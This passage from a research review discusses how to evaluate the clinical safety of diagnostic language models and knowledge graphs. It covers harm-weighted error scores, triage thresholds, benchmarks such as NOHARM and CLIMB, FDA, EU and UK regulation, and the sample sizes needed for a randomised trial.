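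Members of the public have less basis than clinicians for judging a chatbot's answers. When asked to explain their choices, two participants in Bean and colleagues' study treated the chatbot much like a person, and one reasoned that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Several doctors in Saidu and Wall's study worried that clinicians might gradually come to trust such tools over their own reasoning. None of these studies lasted long enough to test whether this happens.

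Whether clinicians see the advice depends on the workflow. In the first version of Penda's system, officers had to ask for the model's opinion, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The version in the trial ran automatically on whatever the officer typed. Doctors also had to ask Saidu and Wall's tool for information, and some missed facts that were in the graph because they didn't know what to ask. An automatic check could warn a confident doctor who is about to miss malaria, but it will also interrupt many doctors who are right.

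Workflow changes can also produce gains that look like an effect of the graph. If a hospital introduced DiagLink and its doctors became faster and more accurate, the guided history and the single screen might account for all of the improvement. To isolate the graph's effect, researchers would have to give clinicians the same model on the same screen and switch the graph on for a randomly chosen half of them.

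Such a trial would have to be very large if it used the Kenyan outcome. With a failure rate of 2%, it would need about 110,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a graph that prevented one failure in ten. This assumes the same allowance for differences between officers that Agweyu and colleagues made. A trial could be much smaller if it enrolled only patients with one particular dangerous disease, or if it checked each diagnosis against later tests.

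## Measuring clinical safety beyond diagnostic accuracy

Suppose two systems diagnose the same 100 patients, ten of whom are having a heart attack, and both systems are 90% accurate. System A's ten errors are colds that it diagnoses as sore throats. System B's ten errors are the heart attacks, which it diagnoses as heartburn.

Weighting errors by harm gives A and B different scores. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) assigns 1 point to a mild error, 8 to a moderate error and 24 to a severe error. The table applies those weights to A, B and a third system, C, which catches every heart attack but raises 30 false alarms.

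| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| Mistakes | 10 colds called sore throats | 10 heart attacks called heartburn | 30 cases of heartburn called heart attacks |
| Harm score if a false alarm is mild | 10 | 240 | 30 |
| Harm score if a false alarm is moderate | 10 | 240 | 240 |

Any weighting that treats a missed heart attack as worse than a mislabelled cold will rank A as safer than B. How C compares with B depends on the weight given to a needless trip to hospital. If the trip counts as a mild harm, C is much safer than B despite being 20 points less accurate, but if it counts as a moderate harm, the two tie. Wu and colleagues chose their weights because those weights kept the ranking of systems stable, not because patients' outcomes supported them. Researchers who use a harm score should also publish the number of each type of error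 so that readers can apply their own weights.

### What a safety evaluation has to measure

| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Missed dangerous diseases | Patients with a dangerous disease whom the system fails to flag, divided by all patients with one |
| False alarms and needless tests | Patients without the disease whom the system flags, divided by all patients without it; also the number of unnecessary tests per 100 patients |
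| Calibrated confidence | Group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size |
| Recognising missing information | The share of unanswerable cases in which the system asks for more or defers, and the share of answerable cases in which it does so needlessly |
| Performance across patient groups | Each of the measures above, separately for each group, with confidence intervals |
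| Effect on the user | Decisions that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, counted separately |

A system can always miss fewer dangerous diseases by raising more false alarms. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, express the trade-off as a threshold. A system should send a patient to the emergency department if

probability of an emergency > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed emergency)

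If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Yamin and colleagues were following up a worrying result about ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Those 64 responses covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and a diabetic emergency, and 28 of the 33 errors were about the asthma attack. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke.

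Yamin and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, on the same cases. These models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms for 12% to 28% of the other patients. All the models ranked patients well by risk, so much of the difference came from their thresholds for flagging an emergency. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. When Yamin and colleagues told that model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in needless referrals.

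Adding facts from a graph may do little to correct a model's badly set threshold for flagging emergencies. The graph could also shift that threshold by accident, for example by adding dangerous diseases to the prompt. If a system misses fewer emergencies with the graph than without it, researchers should check whether it still misses fewer when the false-alarm rates are the same.

How safe a model appears also depends on what counts as a miss. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) defines under-triage as rating a case less urgent than the reference, and severe under-triage as rating it at least two levels too low. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on Nigerian primary care, Llama 3.1 8B never told an emergency patient to stay at home, so it looked perfectly safe under a lenient definition of a miss. But it told 77 of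 100 emergency patients to seek care that day instead of immediately, a delay that could kill someone with bacterial meningitis.

If a system is well calibrated, about 90% of the diagnoses it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If only 70% are correct, the gap is 20 points. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models had poorly calibrated probabilities even though they ranked patients well. A hospital can partly compensate by using its own reviewed cases to choose a decision threshold, but this doesn't help a doctor who takes the percentage on the screen at face value.

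Tests of whether a system recognises missing information need to measure both how often it asks for more when information is missing and how often it asks when nothing is missing. A system that always asks for more would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will detect missing information. In *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how well models sort patient-safety incident reports, some open models had accuracies in the high 70s and 80s but scored as low as 36.5% on detecting missing information.

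Comparing patient groups requires far more cases than calculating an overall score. Ramaswamy and colleagues found under-triage in 17.0% of responses for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, their results are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less under-triage for Black patients to 14 points more, so they can't establish that the system treats both groups equally.

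How many of a system's errors reach patients depends on how users respond to them. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a study in which a model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 59% of those. Clinicians therefore acted on harmful advice in about one encounter in 22, although follow-up found no patients injured by it. Nearly a third of the harmful advice left out a critical possible diagnosis.

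### Partial credit for close diagnoses

Two teams have tried to make scores on DDXPlus, the collection of simulated patients, more informative. *H-DDx*, by Lim and colleagues, gives partial credit for a diagnosis that is close to the right one in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's older disease classification. A program first matches each free-text diagnosis to an ICD-10 code, which it did correctly for 93.1% of 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded. It then adds each code's broader categories to both the system's list and the reference list, and calculates an F1 score from the expanded lists.

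Influenza and pneumonia share a section and a chapter but not a code. If the reference diagnosis is influenza and the system outputs "pneumonia", two of the three entries match, so the F1 is 67%. An output of "migraine" would match none of them and score zero.

Lim and colleagues asked 22 language models for five diagnoses for each of 730 DDXPlus patients. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both the new score and ordinary top-5 accuracy. MediPhi, a small medical model, ranked 20th on accuracy but second on the new score, because it often named related diseases when it missed the right one.

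A list can score higher even though it is worse for the patient. In one case, the true disease was bronchiectasis. GPT-4o listed it and scored 0.21, while MediPhi left it out and scored 0.57 because its list was otherwise closer to the reference list. Lim and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the whole list matters. But a doctor who relied on MediPhi's list might never consider bronchiectasis.

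How close two diagnoses are in ICD-10 also has little to do with how dangerous it is to confuse them. Angina is in the same section as a heart attack, so a system that mistakes a heart attack for angina scores 67%. An answer of "varicose veins" would score 33%, because they are also in the circulation chapter, and "acid reflux" would score zero, although all three answers miss the heart attack. The new score works better for differences in wording, such as "rib fracture" for "spontaneous rib fracture", which the ordinary score counted as wrong.

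H-DDx also inherits the simulator's tidy findings, artificial disease rates and rule-based reference lists.

### Patients with several diseases at once

*CLIMB*, by Kesmen and colleagues, tests whether a model can find every disease in a patient who has up to four. A program creates these patients from DDXPlus by drawing the diseases, picking a record for each from people of the same sex and similar age, and merging the findings. It rejects contradictory combinations and adds one or two unrelated complaints. The table shows how often a system named exactly the right set of diseases.

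| Diseases per patient | Logistic regression, full record | Best of six language models, full record | GPT-5.6, full record | GPT-5.6, asking questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 76.5% | 30.0% | 27% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 23.0% | 10.0% | 6% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 8.5% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 79.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The score is strict. When a patient had only one disease, models often found it but added others that the patient didn't have. Logistic regression succeeded, which shows that the records contain enough information for diagnosis, though it had trained on about 80,000 patients from the same generator.

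Kesmen and colleagues created patient cases with two equally severe diseases and varied which disease's symptoms came first. GPT-5.6 identified the disease whose symptoms came first about twice as often as the other. Forcing it to ask more questions mostly added wrong diagnoses. MedRAG's graph could worsen the bias toward the first disease, because it retrieves the features of only the subcategory that wins its vote, which will usually be the one that best fits the patient's most prominent complaint.

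DDXPlus has no patients with two diseases, so Kesmen and colleagues asked a language model how often each pair of diseases occurs together. Merging records also assumes that diseases add their symptoms, but in real patients one disease can hide another. Diabetes, for example, can dull the chest pain of a heart attack. The merged records also keep the simulator's independent findings. But the main result doesn't depend on DDXPlus alone, because no model named the exact set of diagnoses in more than about 10% of consultations based on ePOCT+, a decision guide for sick children that clinicians used in Tanzania.

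### Benchmarks that score harm directly

NOHARM, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to measure harm. It contains 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, and ten altered versions of each. Three physicians independently rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, from 1 (clearly harmful) to 9 (clearly necessary). A system makes a severe error if it recommends or omits an action and all three physicians rated that choice as severely harmful.

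Among 20 language models and four commercial tools that retrieve medical literature, the share of cases with a potential severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no advice.

The four retrieval tools had the lowest error rates, and as a group they beat the four best general models. The comparison included current models, so the result is encouraging for grounding. But the commercial tools also have their own carefully written instructions, and Wu and colleagues didn't test any of them with retrieval switched off, so retrieval may not explain the whole difference. NOHARM scores what a doctor should do next, so it isn't mainly a test of diagnosis. The automatic grader also marked some actions as omitted when a model had implied them without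 stating them.

Wu and colleagues then randomly varied which resources 101 physicians could use for each case. The physicians' plans scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional references, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* measures unsafe advice about breathing problems. Each model gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk scenarios.

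| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right urgency | 116 of 150 | 106 of 150 | 95 of 150 |
| High-risk case given too little urgency | 4 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| High-risk case at least severely under-triaged | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Any case given too much urgency | 8 of 150 | 10 of 150 | 11 of 150 |

The most accurate model here was also the safest. But with only 50 high-risk responses, ChatGPT-5.5's true under-triage rate could be from about 3% to 19%.

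*IatroBench* (2026) uses a scale of 0 to 4 to score the harm of leaving out needed advice in 60 scenarios. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 got the worst score, 4, while the other five models scored between 1 and 2. Such a failure would barely change a model's average over all 60 scenarios.

Most of these benchmarks are too large for people to grade by hand. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites research in which language models had almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and uses a panel of models instead of a single judge. Wu and colleagues gave their grader the narrower task of matching a model's advice to actions that physicians had already rated. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, so this approach is probably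 better for measuring harm.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, some diagnostic software doesn't count as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) traces the exemption to the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which sets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as a patient's record or published guidelines, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

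The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". Software that offers clinicians a differential diagnosis can also qualify for the exemption, according to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January.

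A diagnostic graph could help a product qualify for the exemption, because a doctor can review the stored facts behind each suggestion. If the product meets all four conditions, its maker doesn't have to show the FDA that the product prevents misdiagnosis. A chatbot that diagnoses patients directly can't use this exemption.

Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by the harm a wrong decision could do: class IIa by default, class IIb if it could seriously worsen someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes. Under EU guidance from 2020, makers should show that the software's output has a valid link to the disease, that the software works reliably, and that it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. Past records can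 supply some of this evidence, so a maker doesn't necessarily need a randomised trial.

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives. They have allowed manufacturers to put much diagnostic software in the lowest-risk class and declare its compliance themselves, although even this class requires a clinical evaluation. The regulator, the MHRA, has proposed moving much of this software into higher-risk classes.

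### A trial of the graph itself

A trial could test whether a graph reduces misdiagnosis by changing only the graph:

1. Enrol adults who come to an emergency department with chest pain, breathlessness, dizziness or abdominal pain.
2. Randomly assign the clinicians to use the same language model on the same screen, with the graph either on or off. Without the graph, the screen should still show the model's own reasons, so that both versions look equally well supported.
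3. Run both versions on every patient in the background, but show the clinician only one. The hidden answers will reveal how often the graph corrects the model and how often it overrides a correct diagnosis.
4. After 90 days, have two specialists review each patient's record, including later tests, and judge whether the diagnosis was wrong, missed or late. They should not see the program's output or know which version the clinician used.
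5. Count missed dangerous diseases, false alarms, unnecessary tests and admissions as well, and report them by patient group.

Assigning clinicians, rather than patients, to each version of the AI prevents a doctor from learning a useful question from the graph and then asking it of patients in the comparison group. A third group of clinicians with no AI would show whether either version improves on ordinary practice.

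The number of patients in each group depends on the error rates without the graph (*p*₁) and with it (*p*₂):

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose clinicians misdiagnose 10% of patients without the graph and 8% with it:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,210

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each one adds slightly less information. With 40 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01 between their results, the trial needs 1 + 39 × 0.01 = 1.39 times as many patients as it would if their results were independent. If researchers also lose track of 10% of patients, each group needs about 4,960 patients and 124 clinicians. The total is close to the 9,691 patients in the Kenyan trial.

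| Error rate without graph | Error rate with graph | Patients in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 1,330 |
| 10% | 8% | About 9,920 |
| 10% | 9% | About 41,700 |

All of these inputs are assumptions that a pilot study should check. Even the trial of 9,920 patients would probably be too small to show that fewer patients were seriously harmed. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that 30.8% of errors cause serious harm, though this figure is contested. If it is correct, detecting the resulting difference in harm would take about three and a half times as many patients.

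Researchers could randomise far fewer patients by including only visits in which the two versions give different diagnoses. Suppose the versions disagree about 20% of patients, and clinicians without the graph misdiagnose 20% of those. Preventing the same two errors per 100 patients overall would then halve the error rate in this group, from 20% to 10%. The formula gives about 196 patients per trial group, before any allowance for clinicians or dropouts, and finding them would take about 1,960 visits. This smaller trial would not measure any effect of the graph on a clinician's trust when both versions give the same diagnosis, and it would be too small to detect rare but serious harms.
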